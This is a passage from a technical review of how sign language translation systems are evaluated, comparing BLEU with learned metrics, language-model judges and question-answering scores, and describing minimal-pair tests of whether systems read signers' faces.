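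The two reruns also disagree with each other. On CSL-Daily, Sincan and colleagues got 10.3 for FLa-LLM and 11.5 for C2RL, while Ranum and colleagues got 16.9 and 7.0. A difference in the scoring program probably doesn't explain all of this, because Ranum and colleagues' score was higher for one system and lower for the other. Part of the disagreement may be because Sincan and colleagues averaged three training runs, while Ranum and colleagues used one set of weights per system.

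GFSLT-VLP is the easiest system to check because its code is public. Its developers reported a BLEU score of 21.44 on the forecasts. Alkain and colleagues got 20.27, and *Corpus Augmentation for Sign Language Translation via LLM-Guided Video Stitching* (2026) reports 21.38. Including results from Sincan and Ranum, the method's scores range from 20.3 to 22.2. SignCL's published lead of 1.3 points over GFSLT-VLP is smaller than that 1.9-point range.

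BLEU scores also depend on the program that computes them. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common ways of computing BLEU for written translation, mainly because programs split and clean the reference text differently. His remedy was SacreBLEU, which processes the reference in a fixed way. The problem has persisted in sign language research, where Sincan and colleagues got 10.41 from nlg-eval and 11.66 from SacreBLEU for the same GFSLT-VLP model on CSL-Daily. The weather references contain no punctuation, but many researchers add a full stop to every output and reference, which raises the score by giving each sentence an easy match. Papers on CSL-Daily often count Chinese characters instead of words, which also raises scores. Few papers state either practice.

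A system's score also depends on which sentences happen to be in the test set. To estimate this effect, Ranum and colleagues drew 2,000 new test sets of the same size from the existing test sentences, allowing repeats, and scored each system on all of them. The middle 95 percent of a system's scores gives its confidence interval. On the forecasts, the intervals extend 2.1 to 2.3 points either side of each score, so those of the lowest system, at 21.1, and the highest, at 23.6, overlap.

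Two systems can differ in quality even if their confidence intervals overlap. Both translate the same sentences, so an easy test set raises both scores, and the difference between them varies less than either score does. Computing that difference on each of the 2,000 resampled test sets would give a more precise comparison and requires only the systems' outputs.

A lead of one or two points over a score from another paper is very weak evidence of a better method. A lead within one paper deserves more trust if the researchers trained both systems under the same conditions, repeated the training and used one scoring program. Even then, it shows that the new system's output matches the references better, which could be because the system writes better German. Testers could check this by masking the signer's hands and face and scoring both systems again. If the lead stays the same, the improvement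 probably has little to do with the hands or face.

Large differences in BLEU are much more reliable. On the full set of weather forecasts, Czehmann and colleagues measured scores of 28.2 for TwoStream-SLT and 14.8 for Signformer, with intervals of about two points or less on either side. Changing how full stops are handled or which sentences are tested would not plausibly reverse that order.

### The case for BLEU

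BLEU takes little compute and needs no graphics processor, and the same program always gives the same outputs the same score. It can also detect small improvements in a controlled comparison. In experiments by Sincan and colleagues, CiCo beat GFSLT-VLP on both benchmarks, and its 1.6-point lead on CSL-Daily was many times the variation between training runs.

The strongest evidence in BLEU's favour comes from Ranum and colleagues, who also scored their six systems by how many questions about the reference's content a language model could answer from each translation. The two scores largely agreed on identical outputs. They ranked the systems in the same order on CSL-Daily. On the forecasts, five of the six systems moved by at most one place, and FLa-LLM moved from sixth to third. This makes sense, because a system that conveys more of the content will usually also produce more of the reference's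 words. The published BLEU ranking differed more from the content ranking, but much of that difference came from the failure to reproduce published scores, which changing the metric would not fix.

The agreement between BLEU and the content score is most convincing on CSL-Daily, where BLEU-4 ranges from 7.0 to 28.2 and almost any reasonable score would give the same order. On the forecasts, the five gloss-free systems are too close together for either score to rank them with confidence, so agreement there means less. The one clear difference on the forecasts was that the content score put SingleStream first by 9.3 percentage points, but BLEU put it second, 0.1 points behind CiCo.

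## Scores that judge meaning: learned metrics, language-model judges and question answering

BLEU gave 58.8 points to a rain forecast with both places wrong and 0 to a correct forecast worded differently from the reference. Several newer scores try to compare meaning instead. BLEURT uses a neural network to predict the rating a person would give. GEMBA and G-Eval prompt a large language model to rate the translation. Question-answering scores count how many questions about the reference a reader could answer from the system's translation. The content score that put SingleStream ahead on the German weather forecasts is one of these.

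### How BLEURT learns to rate

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, built their score on BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text. BERT reads the reference and the output together and returns a list of numbers, v, that describes the pair. One more layer turns the list into a rating:

rating = W × v + b

Training adjusts W, b and BERT itself to make the average squared difference between predicted and human ratings as small as possible.

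Human ratings are scarce, so Sellam and colleagues first trained BLEURT on synthetic data. They altered 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by replacing words with BERT's guesses, translating the passage into another language and back, or dropping words. This produced about 6.5 million pairs of original and altered text. For each pair, the network learned to predict the results of existing tools, including the BLEU score and a program that checks whether one sentence contradicts the other. It then trained on human ratings from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly competition between systems that translate written text. On the 2017 competition's translations into English, BLEURT's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.82, compared with 0.48 for BLEU computed sentence by sentence.

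BLEURT scores usually fall between 0 and 1, and many papers multiply them by 100. The scores are useful mainly for comparing systems, because a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that the translation kept 60 percent of the meaning.

Sellam and colleagues warn that a network trained on ratings of old systems may fail to tell newer and better ones apart. Sign language translation has the opposite problem, because its systems are much worse than those in WMT. They often produce fluent forecasts of the wrong weather, which were probably rare among the translations WMT's judges rated. The network's practice material may help a little, since replacing a word with one of BERT's guesses also gives a fluent sentence with a wrong detail.

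### Asking a language model for a mark

*Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) introduced GEMBA, which needs no training. GEMBA prompts a language model with the source sentence, the human reference and the translation, and the model scores the translation from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). GEMBA then averages the scores over all sentences.

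GEMBA was tested on written translations from WMT 2022, in which professional annotators had marked the errors. The test checked, for each pair of systems, whether a score ranked them in the same order as the annotators did. GEMBA with GPT-4 matched the annotators' order on 89.8 percent of pairs, BLEURT on 84.7 percent and BLEU on 70.8 percent. Two small models from the GPT-3 family did little better than guessing.

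For single sentences, GEMBA's lead over BLEURT almost disappears. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Depending on the languages, it was 0.36 to 0.38 for GEMBA, 0.34 to 0.36 for BLEURT and 0.14 to 0.17 for BLEU. One likely reason for GEMBA's small lead is that GPT-4 mostly used a few values. It gave 53 percent of the translations a 95, and 83 percent got 90, 95 or 100. GEMBA's average over a test set can still separate two systems, but its score for one sentence is not very informative.

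*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of tied scores. The language model works through a list of evaluation steps before marking on a short scale, and the score is the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.6 + 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.9.

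GEMBA also works without a reference. In that mode, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 87.6 percent of pairs because it could compare the translation with the source text. A model judging sign language translation has no source text and would have to understand the video, so in practice researchers give it the reference instead.

### Rewording the same translation

*A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues, 2025) examined how these scores behave on sign language output. It tested the same four systems as Czehmann and colleagues on the German weather forecasts. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote every output in natural, fluent German without access to the video or the reference. Rewording adds no information about the signing, so a score that measures meaning should barely change.

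They also scored the systems against eleven references per clip, the official sentence and ten paraphrases of it.

| System | BLEU, original | BLEU, reworded | BLEU, 11 references | BLEURT, original | BLEURT, reworded | BLEURT, 11 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT | 28.2 | 12.7 | 34.2 | 0.597 | 0.604 | 0.670 |
| SEM-SLT | 23.7 | 10.0 | 26.8 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.594 |
| SpaMo | 22.2 | 9.3 | 26.1 | 0.542 | 0.558 | 0.618 |
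| Signformer | 14.8 | 5.7 | 18.6 | 0.425 | 0.452 | 0.509 |

Rewording cut the BLEU scores of all four systems by more than half. After rewording, the best system, TwoStream-SLT, scored lower than the worst, Signformer, had scored before.

The extra references raised BLEU by 3 to 6 points, partly because each added reference automatically gives the output more chances to match. Even with them, it is unclear which of the two middle systems is better, because SEM-SLT still scores higher than SpaMo on BLEU and lower on BLEURT. SpaMo was also ahead in Czehmann and colleagues' comparison with a deaf signer's translations, though not by a reliable margin.

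BLEURT changed much less than BLEU, but it rose for all four systems. SEM-SLT gained 0.053, which brought it almost level with SpaMo's original score. GPT-4o-mini could correct a mistranslation only by luck, so most of that gain probably came from better German.

Yazdani and colleagues saw the same with language-model judges. They used four (GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.1-8B), and the reworded outputs got a higher GEMBA score in 15 of the 16 combinations of judge and system. The researchers suspect that language models favour text written by language models, a concern that Liu and colleagues had already raised about G-Eval.

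GEMBA scores grammar as well as meaning, so the reworded German may have scored higher simply because it is better German. But Yazdani and colleagues also asked for separate marks from 1 to 5 for fluency and adequacy (how well the translation conveys the content). Adequacy rose in 15 of the 16 combinations and stayed the same in the other. Outside SEM-SLT, the rises were at most 0.13 points, so the effect is usually small. Having a person reword the same outputs would show how much of the effect comes from machine phrasing.

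A judge's preference for machine phrasing would matter most when a system has learned from machine-written text. Dal Bianco, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of every training reference. BLEU rose from 9.56 to 10.33 on the weather forecasts but fell from 94.38 to 92.22 on a very repetitive Greek collection. They attribute the fall to valid wordings that differ from the single reference. Using a language-model judge, they found gains in meaning that BLEU understated. Those gains may be real, but such a judge could also be giving higher scores because the system writes more like GPT-4o.

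The choice of judge makes a bigger difference. GPT-4.1-nano gave TwoStream-SLT's original outputs an average GEMBA score of 64.6, while Qwen3-8B gave Signformer's 74.8. A reader comparing papers that used different judges could therefore mistake the weakest system for the strongest. Rankings varied much less between judges than scores did. Three of the four judges ranked the systems identically, and QwQ-32B swapped only the bottom two. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a study of translation from Pali, also found that GEMBA's usefulness depended on the scoring model and that people still had to review the translations.

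### Fluent mistakes

To see how the scores treat hallucinations, Yazdani and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare each output with its reference and count the unsupported words. An output with one or two unsupported words counted as a small hallucination, one with three or more as a partial hallucination, and one with nearly every word unsupported as a full hallucination.

| System | None | Small | Partial | Full |
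|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT | 296 | 228 | 94 | 24 |
| SpaMo | 204 | 231 | 138 | 69 |
| SEM-SLT | 187 | 222 | 174 | 59 |
| Signformer | 87 | 193 | 185 | 177 |

Every score fell as the hallucinations got worse, so all of them detect the problem on average. BLEU fell most, even where part of the meaning was right. BLEURT and GEMBA fell less, and Yazdani and colleagues suspect that both penalize small errors in fluent sentences too little.

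In one example, the reference translation is a forecast that the weather will slowly calm down at the weekend. SpaMo translated the signing as a forecast of widespread calm and fairly dry winter weather at the weekend. GEMBA scored this translation 65 and a reworded version with the same invented details 85, a score that the prompt reserves for translations with only minor issues. This was an extreme case. For most of the partial hallucinations examined, rewording left the score unchanged or lowered it, and no full hallucination scored above 50.

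Llama-3-70B counted hallucinations by checking translations against the reference, without the video, so it would wrongly count a detail as invented if the interpreter signed it but the German presenter never mentioned it.

### Turning the reference into a quiz

A single mark for a whole sentence doesn't show which facts were wrong. The question-answering protocol of Ranum and colleagues breaks the reference into facts and tests them separately. One open model, Qwen2.5-32B, carries out every step:

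1. It copies from the reference each phrase that carries information, under nine headings such as action, quantity, time, location and negation. In "then a few cloud fields come", these phrases are "come", "a few" and "cloud fields".
2. For each phrase it writes two to four multiple-choice questions, such as "How many cloud fields come?"
3. Each question gets the correct answer and four plausible wrong ones, in shuffled order. A sixth option is always "not stated", so the model can decline to guess.
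4. The question must pass three gates. The model has to answer it correctly when it sees the reference. It has to fail when it sees an empty passage, which removes questions that general knowledge can answer. A last check removes questions for which the reference supports more than one option.
5. The model receives a system's translation in place of the reference and answers the remaining questions from that alone.

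The score is the percentage of correct answers. On the weather forecasts, 5,863 of about 10,000 questions passed the gates, roughly nine per sentence.

Suppose the reference is "tomorrow it will rain in the north and in the west", and four questions remain, one about the day, one about the weather and two about the places. The translation that forecasts rain in the south and east answers two of them correctly and scores 50. "The north and west will get rain tomorrow" answers all four correctly and scores 100, although BLEU ranked it below the other translation.

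The protocol can still penalize reasonable wording. The wrong answers to the cloud question include "several", so a translation with "several cloud fields" would probably lose the point, though few people would call it a bad translation of "a few".

Ranum and colleagues validated the score on written language, where they had human ratings and large sets of paraphrases.

| Test | Measure | BLEU-4 | Question score |
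|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of one sentence, WMT 2019 | Gap to unrelated sentences ÷ spread among rewordings | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| Independent translations of one sentence, WMT 2021 | Same | 3.1 | 23.0 |
| Film subtitle pairs that people rated for similarity | Rank correlation with the ratings | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Pairs with nearly the same words, some with a changed meaning | Chance that a true paraphrase outscores a changed sentence | 0.61 | 0.83 |

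The question score is clearly better on all four tests, but it is weaker at detecting when a sentence swaps who did what. English pairs with a changed meaning still scored 55.7 percent, against 95.4 percent for true paraphrases, because most questions about such a sentence still have the same answers. This is a serious limitation for signing, where the direction of the sign GIVE can determine who gives and who receives.

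Ranum and colleagues also compared the question score and BLEU-4 with human rankings of translation systems from WMT competitions between 2011 and 2024. They used only systems with a BLEU-4 of 30 or less because sign language systems are similarly weak. The question score agreed with the human rankings at least as well as BLEU-4 did in every competition, but the confidence intervals overlap in most competitions.

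One person checked 200 of the pipeline's questions by hand and found 96 percent usable. That person also answered 50 questions using translations produced by sign language systems and agreed with the model on 46. On the other four, the person chose "not stated" and the model picked an answer, so the score is probably slightly too high.

### Six systems under the question score

Ranum and colleagues applied both scores to the same outputs.

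| System | Forecasts: BLEU-4 | Forecasts: questions | CSL-Daily: BLEU-4 | CSL-Daily: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleStream | 23.5 | 65.5 | 28.2 | 61.6 |
| CiCo | 23.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 27.1 |
| FLa-LLM | 21.1 | 55.0 | 16.9 | 41.2 |
| SignCL | 22.7 | 53.8 | 10.9 | 21.2 |
| GFSLT-VLP | 22.2 | 53.5 | 10.9 | 22.7 |
| C2RL | 21.2 | 52.6 | 7.0 | 11.6 |

SingleStream, the only system here that learned from glosses, leads by 9.3 points on the forecasts, but this lead doesn't show in BLEU-4. The other five are within 3.6 points of one another, and their confidence intervals, about 2.5 points either side, all overlap. Despite years of published gains, the gloss-free systems therefore show no measurable difference in content on the field's main benchmark.

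Glosses may make a system better at reading signs, but this is a single system. It is also the only one whose weights came from its own developers, so some of the 9.3 points could come from a difference in training quality.

The question score depends much less than BLEU-4 on familiar sentences. On the tenth of the forecasts least like the training data, systems kept 57 percent of their overall question score but only 12 percent of their BLEU-4. Systems can still earn some of the question score by guessing, since they kept 8 to 15 percent of it on the forecasts when given random numbers in place of the video.

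The protocol is fast enough for routine use. Writing the questions takes under 25 minutes per benchmark on one graphics card, and each additional system adds two or three minutes. When Ranum and colleagues generated the questions ten times, about a quarter of them changed from one run to the next, but each system's score had a standard deviation of at most 0.34 points and the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

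### SLU-2K

*SLU-2K* (Testa, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) provides a fixed set of questions for the same two benchmarks, 1,373 for the weather forecasts and 977 for CSL-Daily. Different laboratories can therefore use identical questions. Each question has a category, such as location or number, so the results show what kind of fact a system loses.

DeepSeek-Chat-V3.2, a language model, wrote each question from the reference sentence, with one correct answer and four wrong ones. It then tried to answer without the sentence. If it succeeded, it wrote new wrong answers and tried again, and Testa and colleagues discarded the question if it succeeded a second time. GPT-5.1 repeated the test on the remaining questions, to remove those that were hard only for DeepSeek. Finally, DeepSeek had to answer each question correctly when given the sentence. These checks removed about two fifths of the original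 4,037 questions. Twenty people then rated the quality of more than a fifth of the final set, and the average was 4.80 out of 5 for the forecasts and 4.69 for CSL-Daily.

To score a system, DeepSeek uses the system's translation to answer the questions. Testa and colleagues evaluated two gloss-free translation systems, MMSTL and SpaMo, and two general models that accept video, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and Gemini 3 Flash.

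| Correct answers (%) | Overall | Location | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSTL, forecasts | 75.2 | 67.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| SpaMo, forecasts | 68.5 | 59.4 | 66.8 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, forecasts | 7.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, forecasts | 5.5 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| MMSTL, CSL-Daily | 56.7 | 62.9 | 25.3 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, CSL-Daily | 5.9 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, CSL-Daily | 5.5 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 3.8 |

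MMSTL and SpaMo differ by 6.7 points on the forecasts, although their published BLEU-4 scores are 1.4 points apart. The category scores are more useful than either system's total, because both systems are much more accurate on times than on places, and a forecast with the right day and the wrong place is of little use to someone deciding whether to travel. On CSL-Daily, MMSTL gets three out of four questions about numbers wrong.

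The general models scored well below the 20 percent that random guessing among five options would give, although Testa and colleagues describe their results as chance level. The low scores probably come from how they built the test. They kept only questions that DeepSeek had answered wrongly without the sentence, and DeepSeek also answers the questions in the test. Given a useless translation, it will tend to make the same wrong choice again. This is useful because a system scores almost nothing when its translation contains no information. But a different answering model might guess right more often, so scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same one.

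### What the reference leaves out

None of these scores uses the video. They judge a translation's meaning only against the reference, which can differ from the signing in two ways.

A reference translation can contain something that nobody signed, such as the word "heavy" when the interpreter signed only showers. The protocol of Ranum and colleagues could then produce the question "How strong will the showers be?", which would penalise a faithful translation, as BLEU does. The empty-passage check doesn't catch this because it tests only whether the question alone gives away the answer. It also doesn't test whether a translation system could guess the answer after training on thousands of forecasts. Yazdani and colleagues' ten extra references wouldn't help either, because paraphrases of a sentence containing "heavy" should all contain it too.

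The reference can also omit something the signer expressed. Suppose a signer moves the vehicle handshape along a bending path and the English caption says only "he drove home". Questions based on the caption will not cover the bends, so a system that ignores the classifier loses no points. A system that writes "he drove home along a winding road" gets no extra credit, and a language-model judge may mark it down for inventing a road. The same applies to any meaning shown on the face that the caption omits, which is why some researchers test facial meaning separately with minimal pairs.

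It is unclear how much this lowers the score, and none of the studies here scored a human translator. One way to find out is to run the translations by the deaf signer in Czehmann and colleagues' study through the question-answering protocol. This would show how many questions a fluent signer can answer from the video, and so how many of the 34.5 points that SingleStream misses are due to the model.

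The evidence that these scores match human judgment also comes from written text rather than signing. BLEURT was trained on ratings of written translations, Kocmi and Federmann tested GEMBA on written translations, and Ranum and colleagues took their four validation sets from written text. The people who checked the questions for Ranum and for Testa compared text with text. Yazdani and colleagues did no human evaluation because they lacked native signers for large-scale annotation. These scores agree better than BLEU with readers of written translations, which is a good reason to prefer them but only indirect evidence that they would agree with a Deaf viewer who had watched the clip.

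If the questions were written from the video, the metric would not depend on the reference. A Deaf signer could watch each forecast and write questions about what the interpreter conveyed, and a second signer could check that the signing contains the answers. At nine questions per clip, the weather test set would need nearly 5,900 questions. The automatic answering step could stay the same.

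## Testing whether systems read the face and body

A signer who wrote questions from the video could ask about everything the interpreter conveyed, including what showed only on the face. Karabüklü and colleagues list the main grammatical uses of the face, head and torso in ASL. Raised eyebrows mark a yes-no question, and a headshake negates a sentence, often together with the sign NOT. Lowered eyebrows or a tilted head accompany questions with words such as "who" or "why". Raised eyebrows also mark a condition, as in "If I see my friend, I will be thrilled", with or without the sign IF. Mouth movements can act as adjectives or adverbs, and a turn of the body can show that the signer is now speaking as somebody else.

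Signs that look alike on the hands can also differ in the face. *Sign Language Recognition and Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a network that had to distinguish the Azerbaijani signs TOURIST and TRAVEL. Using the hands alone, it was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding facial features raised its accuracy to 89 percent. Tu and Weng (2026), in *FEA-SLT*, give the Chinese signs REVENGE and RECIPROCATE as another such pair, along with HOTTER and SNOW in the German weather forecasts.

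An average score over a test set barely reflects whether a system reads the face and body, partly because only a minority of sentences depend on them. In CSL-Daily, 116 of the 1,176 test sentences contain a question mark. The references for the German forecasts have no punctuation at all, so getting a question mark right cannot affect a system's score.

The other reason is that the mistake changes few words. In Chinese, "Have you seen Xiao Zhang?" differs from "You have seen Xiao Zhang" only in a particle before the final punctuation mark. A system that drops the particle and writes a full stop still gets six of the reference's eight characters in the right order and scores 70 BLEU on the sentence. A system that made this mistake on every question in CSL-Daily would lose roughly 30 percent of its score on a tenth of the sentences. That is 3 percent overall, or about 0.7 points for a system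 that scores 23. SignBLEU could penalize a system for missing the brows, but only in a corpus whose annotators labeled them.

### ASL Minimal Translation Pairs

Karabüklü and colleagues built ASL Minimal Translation Pairs (ASL-MTP), a test of 1,275 items that isolates one feature at a time. Each item has an ASL video, a correct English translation, and a wrong one that differs in a single respect. The videos come from a collection of 2,048 sentences by four signers, in which linguists had marked the timing and grammatical function of head, mouth and eye movements as well as the hand signs.

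The test covers nine phenomena. Three depend mainly on the hands: numbers, fingerspelling and classifiers. The wrong translation might change "7" to "8", for example, or "Ann" to "Beth". For questions with a question word, it swaps that word, so "When did father arrive home?" becomes "How did father arrive home?" For conditionals, it replaces "if" with "when". Some videos of negative sentences are paired with a positive translation, and some videos of positive sentences with a negative one. Yes-no questions are likewise paired with statements, and statements with yes-no questions.

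The system doesn't have to write a translation. Instead, the test measures how surprising the system finds each of the two English sentences, given the video. For a sentence s, the surprisal is

S(s) = −(1/|s|) Σ ln p(xₜ | earlier tokens, video)

where |s| is the number of tokens (the units in which the system writes), and p is the probability that the system gives to each one. A pair counts as correct if the wrong sentence has the higher surprisal. Accuracy is the share of correct pairs, and a system that ignored the video would get about 50 percent, unless it favored one kind of sentence.

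For a video of someone signing "Are Jen and Joe married?", the wrong translation is "Jen and Joe are married." The table uses invented probabilities and treats each word as a token, although the system in the study outputs one byte at a time.

| Sentence | Probability of each token | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Are Jen and Joe married? | Are 0.02, Jen 0.1, and 0.5, Joe 0.2, married 0.3, ? 0.9 | 1.64 |
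| Jen and Joe are married. | Jen 0.05, and 0.5, Joe 0.2, are 0.4, married 0.3, . 0.9 | 1.25 |

The wrong sentence has the lower surprisal, so the system fails this pair. The failure comes almost entirely from the first word, because few English sentences in the system's training data begin with "Are". If the system had detected the raised eyebrows and given "Are" a probability of 0.3, the surprisal of the question would have fallen to 1.19 and the system would have passed the pair.

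### What the ASL model uses

Karabüklü and colleagues tested one system, SHuBERT+ByT5. Its video component learned from about 1,000 hours of online ASL and takes the face, each hand and body posture as separate inputs. SHuBERT+ByT5 was the only strong ASL translation model they found that had public weights, a public training process and inputs they could control separately. They tested it on the full videos, then on the same videos with parts of the signer greyed out. They also trained a new version without face input.

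| Phenomenon (accuracy, %) | Pairs | Full video | Eyes and brows hidden | Face hidden | Hands hidden | Trained without the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 119 | 87 | 82 | 77 | 61 | 76 |
| Fingerspelling | 170 | 78 | 75 | 72 | 49 | 74 |
| Classifiers | 150 | 63 | 62 | 59 | 51 | 63 |
| Questions with a question word | 123 | 75 | 74 | 76 | 66 | 54 |
| Negative sentences | 104 | 80 | 77 | 77 | 69 | 81 |
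| Positive sentences | 104 | 65 | 68 | 66 | 34 | 62 |
| Conditionals, hands and face | 155 | 70 | 72 | 70 | 56 | 89 |
| Conditionals, face and head only | 50 | 68 | 68 | 70 | 60 | 72 |
| Statements | 150 | 97 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Yes-no questions, hands and face | 57 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Yes-no questions, face and head only | 93 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 11 |

The model scores highest on statements, at 97 percent, followed by numbers, at 87 percent. It scores lowest on yes-no questions, at 4 and 9 percent. Hiding the eyes and brows leaves both question scores unchanged. Retraining the model without the face raises them by a few points, but they stay far below chance, so unfamiliar grey patches in the test videos aren't the only cause of the failure.

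The score of 4 percent on questions is much worse than guessing because the model almost always chooses the statement, whatever the signer does. It therefore gets 97 percent of the statements right. The average of the two scores is about 52 percent, which is what a model would get if it had a fixed preference and learned nothing from the video about whether the signer was asking a question.

The same averaging shows that the model recognizes negation. With the full video, it scores 80 percent on negative sentences and 65 on positive ones, an average of 72.5. With the hands hidden, it scores 69 and 34, an average of 51.5. These averages are rough because the two directions use different sentences, but they suggest that the model recognizes negation from the hands and hardly at all from the headshake. The 69 percent alone would make it look as if the model still recognized negation with the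 hands hidden.

The yes-no questions are weak evidence about whether the model reads the face. In 57 of the 150, the hands also mark the question, and the model does even worse on these. Its preference for statements overrides the visual evidence, so it might be slightly sensitive to eyebrows without this affecting its accuracy. A stricter test would use two videos of the same hand signs, one with raised brows and one without, and compare the surprisal of the same English sentence given each video. The model's preference for statements would then cancel out, because the English would be identical.

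Conditionals allow a fairer test of the face because the model doesn't score near zero on them. On the 50 that signers marked without the sign IF, it scores 68 percent, and hiding the brows makes no difference. But with 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, and Karabüklü and colleagues caution that they may have too few examples to detect an effect. The results for the version trained without the face are harder to explain. It scores 89 percent on the other conditionals, up from 70, and 54 percent on questions with a question word, down from 75. The gain on conditionals can't come from reading eyebrows, because this version never saw the signers' eyebrows. A stronger general preference for "if" over "when" would explain the gain, though the researchers did not test this.

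Hiding the face lowers accuracy on numbers and fingerspelling, which depend mainly on the hands. Hiding only the mouth has nearly the same effect, lowering accuracy from 87 to 78 percent on numbers and from 78 to 70 percent on fingerspelling. Karabüklü and colleagues suggest that the signers mouth some of these words and that the model uses the mouthing, but the collection has no mouthing labels to check this against.

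Whether systems read the body has been tested less. When the researchers left only the hands visible, accuracy on classifiers fell from 63 to 53 percent. This fits the way classifiers work, because the model takes the location of the hands from body posture. But none of the nine phenomena depends mainly on the torso, so ASL-MTP cannot show whether a system follows a signer who turns to play two people in a conversation.

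### BLEURT on the same videos

Karabüklü and colleagues also used BLEURT to score the model's translations of the videos. On a scale from 0 to 1, the yes-no questions marked only by the face and head averaged 0.52, one of the highest averages of any group. Numbers, on which the model chose the right sentence 87 percent of the time, averaged 0.50. A reader with only the BLEURT scores would not know that the model has a problem with questions.

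BLEURT compares whole sentences, so other mistakes obscure whether the model understood the feature being tested. For "Why do you have to move out of San Diego?", the model wrote "Why do you think this is ASL?" It recognized the question word, but the BLEURT score is only 0.24. Across the phenomena, the correlation between BLEURT and success on the minimal pairs ranges from −0.17 to 0.36.

Good results on minimal pairs don't imply good translations, because a model can choose correctly between "7" and "8" without being able to translate the sentence. The test also needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. These results come from one model and four signers, who were filmed for a linguistic collection rather than in ordinary conversation. The English preferences that distort the scores for questions could also distort choices between "if" and "when", or between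 a common name and a rare one.

### A conversation settled by the mouth

Wang and Bono (2026), in a workshop paper also called *Beyond BLEU*, examine how the mouth works in conversation. They analyze a recording of two Deaf adults from Gunma, Japan, trying to find a shared sign for "anime". Over seven attempts, the pair try a regional sign, similar-looking signs and fingerspelling. They finally settle on a hand sign they had already used for comics, and distinguish the new meaning only by mouthing *a-ni-me* instead of *ma-n-ga*.

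Wang and Bono argue that systems trained to turn whole videos into text would miss the correction and translate both attempts as "manga". They reason that such systems give most weight to large movements and lose the small movements of the mouth, while their benchmark scores stay high. They measured right-hand movement and mouth opening in the first and last attempts. The correlation between the two attempts was 0.34 for the hand and −0.17 for the mouth.

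The example is good, but the paper doesn't run any translation system on it, so the claim about what the systems would do is a prediction. The measurements don't support the prediction very well either. A correlation of 0.34 is low, so the hand movements also differed considerably. The paper's table lists the first attempt under one participant and the last under the other, so some of the difference may be between the two people. How far the mouth is open is also weak evidence of which word it is forming.

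The recording shows what a useful test item could look like. Linguists could collect cases in which signers correct a misunderstanding with the mouth alone, as Wang and Bono propose, and ask a system to translate the sign before and after the correction. The items would come from real conversation instead of English sentences that researchers had altered. Finding enough cases would be slow because someone has to watch the conversations and recognize each correction.

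### Adding the face to a translation system

Other researchers instead give a system better information about the face and check whether its translations improve. Tu and Weng built FEA-SLT on top of SpaMo, which already receives the whole picture, including the face. They added a network that processes close-ups of the face and had been trained to sort 35,887 photographs into seven categories, such as anger and surprise. Another module then adjusts the facial information using the manual information, and vice versa.

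Several teams have tried something similar. The table shows each system's BLEU-4 before and after the addition.

| Study | What it added | Benchmark | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary, Xu and Nwogu (2024) | Points on the face | German forecasts | 9.82 | 9.87 |
| *Including Facial Expressions in Contextual Embeddings for Sign Language Generation* (2022) | Facial points and muscle movements | German forecasts | 11.32 | 10.61 |
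| Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) | Lip-reading | German forecasts | 20.72 | 22.33 |
| Tu and Weng | Facial expressions | German forecasts | 24.76 | 26.38 |
| Tu and Weng | Facial expressions | CSL-Daily | 21.48 | 22.94 |

The face therefore helps some systems and not others, and how they combine it with the hands seems to matter. In *SignMouth*, Wu and colleagues found that simply joining lip-reading to the rest of the video lowered BLEU from 19.87 to 18.93. Lip-reading helped only after they also trained the system to match videos with sentences. The gain of 1.61 in the table is the difference between two versions that both had this extra training.

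Tu and Weng's gains are statistically significant on both benchmarks. They resampled the test sentences 10,000 times, and the gain on the forecasts was between 0.51 and 3.21 points in 95 percent of the samples. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few lucky sentences, but they trained each version only once, so it might not hold after retraining, as they acknowledge. Other choices in the system matter almost as much. Removing label smoothing, a standard technique against overconfidence, lowers the score by 0.84 points, and removing the example translations from the prompt lowers it by 0.50.

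Even a gain that survives retraining wouldn't prove that a system reads grammar from the face. The added network could help by recognizing mouthing or the signer, or the larger system could be easier to train. Replacing the emotion-trained network with one trained on ordinary images still produced about half of the total gain (25.58, up from 24.76), so only part of the benefit depends on knowledge of expressions. A direct control would give the trained system a face from a different video. If BLEU stayed the same, the system would not be using what the face conveys. Tu and Weng list masking parts of the face as future work.

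They also tested 84 sentences from CSL-Daily where the face should matter, choosing ones that had words such as "afraid" or question words and in which the signer's expression was noticeable. Adding the face raised BLEU on these sentences from 24.57 to 30.22, a much larger gain than on the whole test set. This is the best evidence in the paper that the system uses expressions. But signers also express "afraid" and "who" with their hands, and CSL-Daily has no labeled pairs of sentences with the same hand signs and different faces.

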